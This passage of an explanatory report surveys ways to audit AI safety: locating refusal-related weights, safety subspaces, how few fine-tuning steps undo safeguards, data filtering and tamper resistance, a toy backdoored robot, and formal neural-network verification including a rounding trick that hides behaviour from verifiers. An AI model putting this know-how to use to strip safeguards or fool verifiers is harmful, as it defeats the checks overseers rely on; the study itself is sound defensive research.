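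Other studies locate safety behaviour in different parts of the model. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each weight by how sharply a measure of safety changes when that weight changes. In ordinary models, the highest-scoring weights are in the attention value matrices of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs, they are in the MLPs of late layers. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched only the MLP outputs of six Llama and Gemma models. They found the relevant components concentrated in the early layers and the last layer, with few in the middle layers, where Zong and colleagues had found the most useful block.

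The studies used different models and measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. A weight can be active during refusals without being the one whose change affects them most, and neither property guarantees that copying the weight into another model will transfer the behaviour. But an auditor certifying "the safety weights" would have to pick one of these measures, and the choice would largely determine which weights the certificate covered.

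### Why a location is not yet a cause

A high score shows that a weight is active when the model refuses, but doesn't show that the weight causes the refusal. Karamat and Chamon compute their scores only on the response tokens, while the model is writing its refusal. A high-scoring weight might therefore help the model recognise a harmful request, or it might only help produce the words "I'm sorry". Their behavioural test doesn't separate these possibilities, because it checks for typical refusal phrases in the answer.

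Changing the weights and observing the effect is better evidence, provided there is a control. If altering 13 million selected weights weakens refusal, altering 13 million others might do the same. Karamat and Chamon report that the model kept nearly all its general ability, so broad damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, but they leave the comparison with randomly chosen weights to future work.

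Kasliwal and colleagues do include a useful control. Their method, C-ΔΘ, looks for a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out a behaviour. They run the model on a harmful prompt followed by the opening words of a refusal, then on the same prompt followed by the opening words of a compliant answer. They use an attribution method to estimate how much each MLP output channel contributes to the difference in the model's predictions. They then compute an update that makes the model refuse more requests in one category, such as crime, and apply it only to the circuit's weights, which are under 5% of the total. As the control, they apply the same kind of update to the same type of matrix without restricting it to the circuit.

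In the crime category, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 42.2% of harmful prompts and 1.2% of harmless ones. The circuit-restricted update raised these rates to 83.6% and 2.6%, and the unrestricted update raised them to 86.0% and 15.4%. Restricting the update to the circuit made it much more selective, which is good evidence that the search found something relevant. But the unrestricted update increased refusal of harmful prompts just as much, so the experiment doesn't show that refusal has to come from the circuit. The gain in selectivity also varies, and on hate speech the same model refused about 1% of harmless prompts after either update. Across all models and categories, the circuit-restricted versions refused between 0.6% and 15.8% of harmless prompts according to the results table, although the text gives the maximum as 12.8%.

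Even proof that the located weights cause refusal would not be enough for the certificate imagined at the start of this section. The certificate assumes that refusal will survive as long as those weights stay the same, but changing other weights can also remove it. In the warehouse robot, for example, the sticker weight is 0, so its product with any activation is 0 and every ranking would put it last. Yet changing that weight alone can create the backdoor.

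### Keeping fine-tuning out of a safety subspace

Researchers can look for a subspace (a set of directions in which a weight matrix can change) instead of a list of weights. Each direction may involve every row of the matrix. If safety training changed the matrix mainly in a few directions, a developer could add a structural constraint that prevents later fine-tuning from changing the matrix in those directions.

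Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, build such a subspace by subtracting the weights of the base model from those of the safety-trained model. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this difference into perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the change each accounts for. The first k directions form the columns of a matrix U_k. If ΔW is the change that later fine-tuning makes to the safety-trained model, then

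P_k = U_k·U_kᵀ

part of ΔW inside the subspace = P_k·ΔW

share of ΔW inside the subspace = ‖P_k·ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The constraint is P_k·ΔW = 0, and a developer can enforce it by subtracting P_k·ΔW from each update.

Suppose that safety training moved the weights of a matrix with two rows and one column along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that fine-tuning then changes them by (1, 0). The part of this change along the safety direction is (0.36, 0.48), which holds 36% of the change's squared size. Subtracting it leaves an allowed update of (0.64, −0.48). In a real matrix, the auditor also needs to know what share to expect by chance. A random update to a matrix with 4,096 rows would have about 1% of its squared size inside any 40-dimensional subspace, so finding 1% there would not suggest that fine-tuning had targeted safety.

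Whether the constraint protects safety depends on what is in the subspace, and Ponkshe and colleagues found nothing specific to safety there. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should have contained a larger share of the weight change from the harmful training than from the mathematics training. Instead, the shares were similar for both kinds of training and close to those for random subspaces of the same size.

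The leading directions mattered more than random ones, but for both mathematics and harmfulness. When the researchers kept only the part of an update inside the subspace of leading directions, the model retained more of what it had learned than when they used a random subspace. They concluded that any training has a strong effect in these directions.

They also tested the constraint on a dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful. Without the constraint, training on this dataset raised Qwen-2.5 7B's accuracy on mathematics from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the part of the update inside the subspace reduced both increases. A developer could therefore use the constraint to make fine-tuning change the model less, but not to filter out the harmful changes.

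Ponkshe and colleagues then asked whether some other subspace might hold safety. The weight updates from safety training and harmful fine-tuning never had the largest overlap among the pairs compared, even though the two push refusal in opposite directions and so might be expected to act in the same subspace. In the models with general alignment training, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled those for harmless prompts. This is strong evidence against a simple linear subspace for safety in these models. It doesn't rule out a more complicated structure, but that would also be harder to turn into a constraint that an auditor can check.

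### Bounding both weights and activations

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "safety subspace" in nearly the opposite sense. They mean the directions in which fine-tuning can still change the weights under their projection, described earlier. They argue that even a good constraint on weights needs a matching constraint on activations.

Their argument concerns a single layer, which multiplies its input activations h by its weights W and applies a simple function f to the result, so that y = f(W·h). Let W₀ and h₀ be the values before fine-tuning, and ΔW and Δh the changes. If the changes are small, the output changes by approximately

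Δy ≈ f′(W₀·h₀) ⊙ (W₀·Δh + ΔW·h₀)

where f′ is the slope of f and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The output can therefore change because the layer receives different activations or because it has different weights.

If a developer bounds only the weights, so that ΔW is close to zero, the term W₀·Δh remains, and the layer still passes on any change from earlier layers. With a weight of 2, an input that moves from 1 to 1.5 moves the output from 2 to 3, although the layer itself has not changed. If the developer bounds only the activations on a set of reference prompts, the weights can still change in ways that don't show up on those prompts. For example, a layer might have weights (1, 0) and receive the input (1, 0) on every reference prompt. If fine-tuning changes the weights to (1, 3), the output on every reference prompt is still 1, but the output on a new prompt with the input (1, 1)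 rises from 1 to 4.

The argument against bounding only the weights applies when the constraint covers only some of the matrices, or allows small changes that accumulate over many layers. If every weight stayed exactly the same, the same prompt would produce exactly the same activations. Peng and colleagues' weight constraint applies to the MLPs' output matrices, so activations can still shift if, for example, the attention weights change.

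Their remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning that grows as features associated with refusal drift from their original values on harmful prompts. They pick out these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues report that the combination gave the lowest harmfulness scores in their comparison, on four models. It is still not a guarantee, because the penalty only discourages drift and, like the weight constraint, depends on the choice of sample prompts.

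### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

An auditor who cannot find where a safeguard sits in the weights can still measure its durability, meaning how much further training would undo it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters, and a little further training is often enough to remove their safeguards. The auditor chooses an ability to test, a training procedure, and a threshold at which the safeguard is considered undone, then counts the training steps or tokens needed to reach that threshold.

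Refusal training is easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and conclude that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards, including those designed to resist it. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them. This is probably because safety training after pretraining leaves the underlying knowledge in place and changes the model's behaviour only superficially. Unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, has mostly proved fragile too.

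O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored much lower on questions that serve as a fairly harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, but did about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They resisted relearning the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. Further training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly restored the knowledge in models protected only by unlearning, but not in the filtered models.

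O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, because someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, and note that the proxy datasets and tests alone cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering removes only what the model would have memorised, so the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt. No combination of safeguards withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse, which require no precise knowledge.

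Later work has produced very different numbers. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. Their own method pretrains a model on filtered data and, at regular intervals, briefly trains it to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The figures below are for their largest models.

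| Safeguard | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20× |

Suppression's advantage grew with model size, from about 3× in the smallest model to 20× in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the data used to pretrain the largest model. On medical questions, suppression's lead over word-level filtering also disappeared by the end of a longer run.

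Filtering lasted for 300 million tokens of further training in one study and 0.1 million in the other, largely because the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer difficult questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical text, which a model may learn to do partly by picking up vocabulary and style. The models, subjects and amounts of filtering also differed. A durability figure is therefore useful for comparing safeguards within one study, but it means little unless the reader knows what was tested. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds similar limits in biology models, where further training restores almost all the performance lost through filtering, although the computation required rises with model size.

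Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, raise the more basic objection that no measure of what a model knows or does at release can determine how long a safeguard will last. The same function can be written in different weights, as the original and rescaled robots show. Those versions can learn at different speeds, but no such measure can distinguish them. With an obstacle five metres away, one small training step of the same kind changes the rescaled robot's speed about 2.4 times as much as the original's.

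They tested this on O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rewrote the weights of the filtered and unfiltered models without changing what either computed, then trained each version for 293 steps on questions about the filtered subject.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Accuracy on new questions after 293 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 60.0% |
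| Unfiltered, rewritten weights | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original weights | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten weights | 125 | 54.0% |

Rewriting the weights was enough to make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering only seems durable because of how the weights happened to be written, but their results support a weaker claim. The rewritten filtered model caught up on the training questions but still scored six percentage points lower on new ones, which suggests that it lacked some knowledge the unfiltered model had. That gap is uncertain because there were only three runs per version. The test was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

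Their objection to certification is harder to answer. They distinguish a certificate that covers one specified training procedure from one that covers every procedure in a family, including those that rewrite the weights first. The broader certificate can guarantee a safeguard only for as long as the fastest procedure in the family takes to undo it. An experiment that undoes a safeguard after a million tokens shows that it lasts no longer than that against the procedure used. But when an experiment fails to undo the safeguard, we learn only that this procedure needed more tokens, and an untried one may be faster.

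## Proving that a network obeys a rule on every input

An experiment covers only the cases somebody tries, but a proof can cover infinitely many at once, as one line of algebra did for the warehouse robot's stopping rule. In some networks, a simple condition on the weights guarantees that the network obeys a useful rule. For others, software can search for a proof, and often finds one within minutes if the network is small or the rule covers a narrow range of inputs.

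### Rules that follow directly from the weights

The simplest case is the constraint, described earlier, that no multiplier is negative. An auditor can check this in one pass over the weights. The constraint makes a network monotone if the activation function, which the network applies after each layer's multiplications, never falls when its input rises. The most common activation function, max(0, x), called ReLU, meets this condition.

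The constraint can also apply to a single input. For the robot's speed to be monotone in distance, only the distance weights in the first layer and all weights in later layers have to be non-negative. The safe robot whose sticker marks a slow zone passes this constraint, although it failed the broader one because its sticker weight is −2.

The guarantee limits what a network can learn. With ReLU and non-negative weights, the output can rise only at a constant or increasing rate, so the robot's speed could not grow with distance and then level off at 2 metres per second. A designer can solve this with an activation function that never falls but is flat at both ends, such as min(1, max(0, x)).

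A second kind of constraint limits how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and standard software computes it quickly. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so multiplying the norms of all the layers gives an upper bound on the whole network's sensitivity, called a Lipschitz constant. If three layers have norms of 2, 1.5 and 1, the bound is 3, and an input change of length r changes the output by at most 3r.

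This gives a certificate for a classifier, a network that computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest. Suppose that for one image the top score leads the runner-up by 1.2. The lead shrinks fastest if the top score falls and the other rises by the same amount, and then it shrinks by √2 times the length of the output change. The label therefore cannot change as long as √2 × 3 × r is less than 1.2, so

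certified radius = 1.2 / (√2 × 3) ≈ 0.28

If the image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, this covers changing every pixel by up to 0.01, or changing a single pixel by 0.28.

The bound is often much higher than the network's true sensitivity, because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks. Suppose the first layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.1, and the second multiplies the results by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they multiply each input by at most 0.2, a twentieth of the bound.

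A limit of 0.25 on the product of the norms would catch the backdoored warehouse robot but misjudge two others. The original and rescaled robots both have a product of 0.2 and pass. The backdoored robot has a product of about 2.01 and fails, even if the auditor doesn't know about the sticker. But the safe slow-zone robot has the same product and also fails, while the robot with the flipped sign bit passes even though it never stops. It can pass because low sensitivity guarantees only that small input changes have small effects, not that the robot stops when it should.

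### Searching for a proof in a trained network

Ordinary training rarely produces weights that meet such a simple condition, so a verifier, a program that looks for proofs, has to analyse what the network computes. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose the rule is that y is at most 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates a lower and upper limit for each quantity in the network, working from the inputs to the output. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so both ReLUs lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method has not proven the rule. It has not disproven it either, because y may never reach 2. The method treats the two ReLUs as if both could be 1 at once, when one of them is always 0.

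The verifier can recover this information by splitting the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x1 is smaller than x2, the first ReLU is 0 and the second is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the rule holds. For the stricter rule that y is at most 0.9, the verifier would find a counterexample, an input that breaks the rule, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which gives y = 1.

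Interval arithmetic can check the robot's stopping rule without any splitting, even when the sticker value m can be anything from 0 to 1. It proves the rule for the original robot. For the backdoored robot, it gives an upper limit of 2 on the speed, and running the network with d = 1 and m = 1 confirms that the robot reaches that speed. The verifier does not have to guess the trigger, as long as the rule lets the sticker input vary.

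Most modern tools use linear bound propagation, which replaces the plain numbers with formulas in the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Applying this line to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the method proves y ≤ 1 without splitting. It is still an approximation, because the line equals 0.5 at z = 0, where ReLU is 0. Such errors can accumulate over many layers until the final bound is useless.

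The tool then picks a ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and computes new bounds for each. It sets aside any case in which the rule is now proven and splits the others again, a method called branch and bound. If n ReLUs are undecided, there can be up to 2^n cases, and because the problem is NP-hard, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. For networks with only a few inputs, a tool can also split the input region into smaller boxes.

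Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools run on graphics processors and combine linear bounds with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts its bounds by gradient ascent, so each case needs fewer further splits.

Two older approaches hand the problem to general-purpose solvers. Mixed-integer programming gives every ReLU a switch a, which is either 0 or 1. For an input z between −1 and 1, the output r then has to satisfy

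r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ a, r ≤ z + 1 − a

These inequalities force r to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0, so they describe ReLU exactly. The solver searches for the inputs and switches that make y as large as possible. Allowing fractional values for the switches makes the problem much easier, but the highest possible r is then (z + 1)/2, the same straight line as before.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines logic with arithmetic. It starts from the assumption that the rule is broken, sets each ReLU to active or inactive, and checks whether the resulting inequalities can all hold. In the example, if both ReLUs are active, x1 must equal x2, so y is 0 and cannot exceed 1.5. The solver records this conflict and never tries the combination again. If it rules out every combination, it has proven the rule.

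Branch and bound, integer programming and SMT are complete when their arithmetic is exact, meaning that they return either a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete.

### From days to seconds on a collision-avoidance system

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice about turning. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published ten rules for these networks together with Reluplex, an SMT solver built to check them. Such a rule might forbid the advice to hold course when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

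Four of the rules apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. Ladner and colleagues note that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

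In a quarter of the cases, the network breaks the rule somewhere in the region, and the tool returns an input where this happens. These counterexamples are as useful as the proofs, because an engineer can respond by retraining the network or deciding that the rule was too strict.

The 2026 competition also tested whether ACAS Xu networks satisfy 50 monotonicity rules. These rules compare a network's outputs on two inputs, which the competition's older rule format could not express. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Auditors therefore should not expect ordinary training to produce monotonicity, and developers who promise it will probably have to build it into the weights.

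### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, which discourages guessing. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the questions (94%), proving that the rule held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

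That figure makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the questions concern one set of tiny sentence classifiers. Results for individual sets are more informative, and the table gives α,β-CROWN's for seven of them.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proven | Counterexample | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
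| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

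The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its rules, while it left more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers unanswered. Some of the VGG16 rules let only a single pixel change, so most activations barely change, whereas the transformer rules let every pixel change by up to 1/255 of its range. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, are also harder to bound because they multiply activations by one another, so their behaviour can't be split into linear pieces.

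The transformer set leaves out every question that a simple bound could settle or for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so a result of 61.5% on the remaining questions is better than it looks. But the transformers were also made easier to verify. They have only two or three layers and classify just 60–62% of ordinary test images correctly. Llama 3 70B has about a million times as many parameters.

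For most of the image classifiers, the rule is that no small change to one particular picture changes its label. A proof covers infinitely many altered versions of that picture but has to be redone for a different one. Repeating this for many test images gives a percentage called certified accuracy, which is a measurement even though each result in it is a proof. Each ACAS Xu rule instead covers a whole region of situations. One set of control problems in the competition goes further, with rules that must hold for every state the system can be in. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these problems, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

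Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove for 66.0% that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel alters the label. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. The tool reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 6.6% of images for the first network, so that network may be robust on somewhat more than 66.0% of them.

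Simple methods can answer many questions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds without splitting, and stops if neither works. It answered 1,551 of the 3,373 questions, or 46%. An auditor could reasonably start with such a tool and keep the computationally heavy search for the questions it leaves unanswered.

### Trusting the verifier

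Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Anyone with the network can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but an auditor given a claimed proof would have to repeat the search or trust the tool. The competition does not yet require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be a major improvement for a certificate that other people are meant to rely on.

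The organisers judged 94 of NeuralSAT's results in the main track to be incorrect or to lack a valid counterexample, along with 58 of nnenum's, 10 of ACT's and one of α,β-CROWN's. Some of these errors may be trivial. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. But a regulator who received a certificate from one of these tools could not tell from the certificate alone whether a bug had affected it.

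On the vision transformers, for example, ACT claimed to prove all 200 rules, while the next-best tool proved 123. This could be a real advance or an error, and the set can't show which, because its proposers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples. Two other sets in the competition test for such errors directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks. The other contains counterexamples that its proposers deliberately made hard to find, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on that set.

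Some tools also report "proven" on weaker grounds. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports a rule as proven if the extremes it finds do not break it. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. Another tool, NNV, can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An auditor therefore has to know both the tool and the method that produced a result.

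Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-best tool, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It answered 3,108 questions without a penalty, a better record for correctness than several tools written mostly by hand over many years. Trusting its 1,947 proofs is still hard to justify, because people may not have read the program closely. Independently checkable proofs would remove most of that worry.

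### Networks designed for verification

A designer can also arrange a network so that its size hardly affects the proof. Francobaldi and Lombardi (2025), in *SMLE*, do this for rules of the form "if the input satisfies Q, the output satisfies R". A large network first turns the input into a list of intermediate values. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each value, and the architecture clips every value to its limits:

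clipped value = max(lower, min(upper, value))

A final linear layer turns the clipped values into the output. The verifier only has to check the simple models and this last layer, because the large network cannot move any value outside the limits.

Suppose a large network reads the warehouse robot's camera and outputs one value, which is clipped to give the robot's speed. The lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.2·d − 0.2. With an obstacle half a metre away (d = 0.5), the upper limit is −0.1. If the large network outputs 1.9, clipping first reduces it to −0.1 and then raises it to 0. The upper limit is zero or less at every distance up to one metre, so the robot stops at those distances whatever the large network outputs.

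The check is sound but conservative. If the upper limit were 0.2·d instead, the verifier would report that a speed of 0.1 is possible at half a metre. This could be a false alarm, because the large network might never output a positive value at that distance. A failed check is therefore inconclusive, and the designer has to change the limits or the last layer until the check passes.

Francobaldi and Lombardi make these changes during training. After every ordinary training step, their method looks for a serious potential violation and makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that removes it. After training, it repeats the repair until no violation remains or it reaches a limit on attempts. The network has a guarantee only if no violation remains, and every network in their experiments met that condition. The rules included a limit on how far consecutive forecasts in a time series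 may differ and a ban on giving certain pairs of labels to the same item.

They compared the method with two alternatives. Correcting only the training data gave no guarantee, and in the worst cases the resulting models broke the rule on more than half of the test examples. Correcting each output after the model produced it did guarantee the rule, but made the model about 8,000 times slower on the hardest labelling tasks. Their own networks took about twice as long to run as unconstrained ones and were usually slightly less accurate. The guarantee seems worth these drawbacks when the rule is known before training. Unlike the switch that cuts the robot's motor, the limits are part of the model, so copying the file copies them too, although a person who can edit the file can remove them.

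Other rules concern what happens over many steps, such as "complete both deliveries without running low on fuel". *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* tests such rules on small networks that choose actions in a simulated environment. Two language models wrote the networks' weights directly, without training. A program called Storm then checked each network. It starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. From these states and their probabilities, it calculates how likely the network is to satisfy the rule.

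The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the environments had between 17 and about 16,500 states. In all 18 main runs, the first network the language model wrote achieved the best possible probability. On a slippery grid with holes, however, the best possible chance of reaching the goal is only 82.2%. The proof shows that no other network could do better, but not that this chance is high enough to be safe.

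In one case, a simulated taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on fewer than four units of fuel. One network satisfied the rule with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The language model then revised the network's weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the probability of satisfying the rule fell to 0. The accuracy score includes many states that the taxi never reaches, and a single wrong action on its actual route can break the rule. After Storm reported the failure, the language model repaired the weights in one round.

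A related experiment took six networks written for two jobs and checked them on three. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered only the two-job task. They also depended on the simulated environment, so the calculated probability would no longer apply if a real taxi used more fuel than the simulated one.

### The input region, the rule and the arithmetic

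All these methods need a precisely bounded set of inputs. Such a set is easy to define when the inputs are distances and speeds with physical limits, but much harder for images, because nobody has a formula for "every picture of a runway". One solution is to put a second network in front that generates images from a few numbers. A set of questions in VNN-COMP uses this approach for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene, and nine tools answered all 60 questions about it. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce within the stated ranges. They don't show that the generator can produce everything a real camera might see, which has to be tested separately.

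The sentence classifiers have a similar limitation. Their designers took a sentence, generated many rewordings, converted each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains all the results. A proof covers the whole box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a rewording that nobody generated might fall outside it. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the much larger language model that converts sentences into numbers.

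So many published proofs are about small changes to images partly because a proof needs an exact specification. The rule "the label stays the same" is easy to write as inequalities for any classifier, even when it isn't the rule that matters most to the classifier's users.

The last requirement is that a proof account for rounding. Many proofs treat parameters and activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which equals 1. A computer gets 1 in double precision, but single precision stores fewer digits, so the computer rounds away the 1 and gets 0. An attacker could make the robot's network subtract ten times this sum from the intended speed before a final ReLU. A verifier that works with exact numbers would find that the robot stands still at any intended speed below 10 metres per second. On a single-precision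 chip, the network would subtract 0 and the robot would drive.

Rounding can also break guarantees that follow from the weights. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign always rises, flattening out at both ends. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it falls at some points in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a network built to be monotone may not be exactly monotone in use. The falls are tiny and would hardly matter for a robot's speed, but they still violate the rule as written. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines a similar problem with sensitivity bounds.

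One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter rule. If rounding can change an output by at most 0.01, a proof that y never exceeds 1.49 in exact arithmetic also shows that it never exceeds 1.5 on the real machine. This requires a reliable limit on the rounding error, which depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Some verifiers can account for rounding themselves. PyRAT, the third-placed tool in VNN-COMP, can do this when it runs on an ordinary processor. It is also possible to verify the program code that runs the network, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* notes that tools for this do not scale well to large networks.

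The organisers of VNN-COMP faced the same difficulty when judging counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted inputs that missed the rule's limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a rule while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on another system. A certificate based on a proof should therefore name the numerical precision, software and type of chip it covers, and expire if the operator changes any of them.

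## What can be proven about a language model

There are two separate obstacles to proving a language model safe. The first is size. Llama 3 70B has about 500 times as many parameters as the largest network in VNN-COMP, and 80 layers where the competition's vision transformers have two or three. The second is that nobody can state exactly what "safe" should mean for most of what such a model does, so even a much faster verifier would still need a rule to check.

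### Loose bounds and missing rules

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, too many to check one at a time. A verifier therefore has to bound the model's behaviour over many prompts at once. Over 80 layers, these bounds are likely to become vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, like "the accuracy is at least 0%".

Capping a network's sensitivity gives useful certificates for small image classifiers but helps much less with language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a cap limits the effect of small changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens, while users change text by whole tokens. A strict cap also makes it harder for attention to single out one relevant token among many.

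The second obstacle is specifying the property to be proven. The same instructions for making a chemical may be fine in a teacher's lesson plan and dangerous in a poisoner's hands, so no test of the text alone can settle whether they are harmful. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) accept in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so they use an exact rule as a stand-in, such as "the response contains none of these 3,294 email addresses". A program can apply this rule to any response, but a response that spells out an address as "jane at example dot com" would pass. A proof that a model follows such a rule therefore guarantees safety only to the extent that the rule captures what is harmful.

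### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, uses these products to calculate a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the model's response to one prompt obeys a rule.

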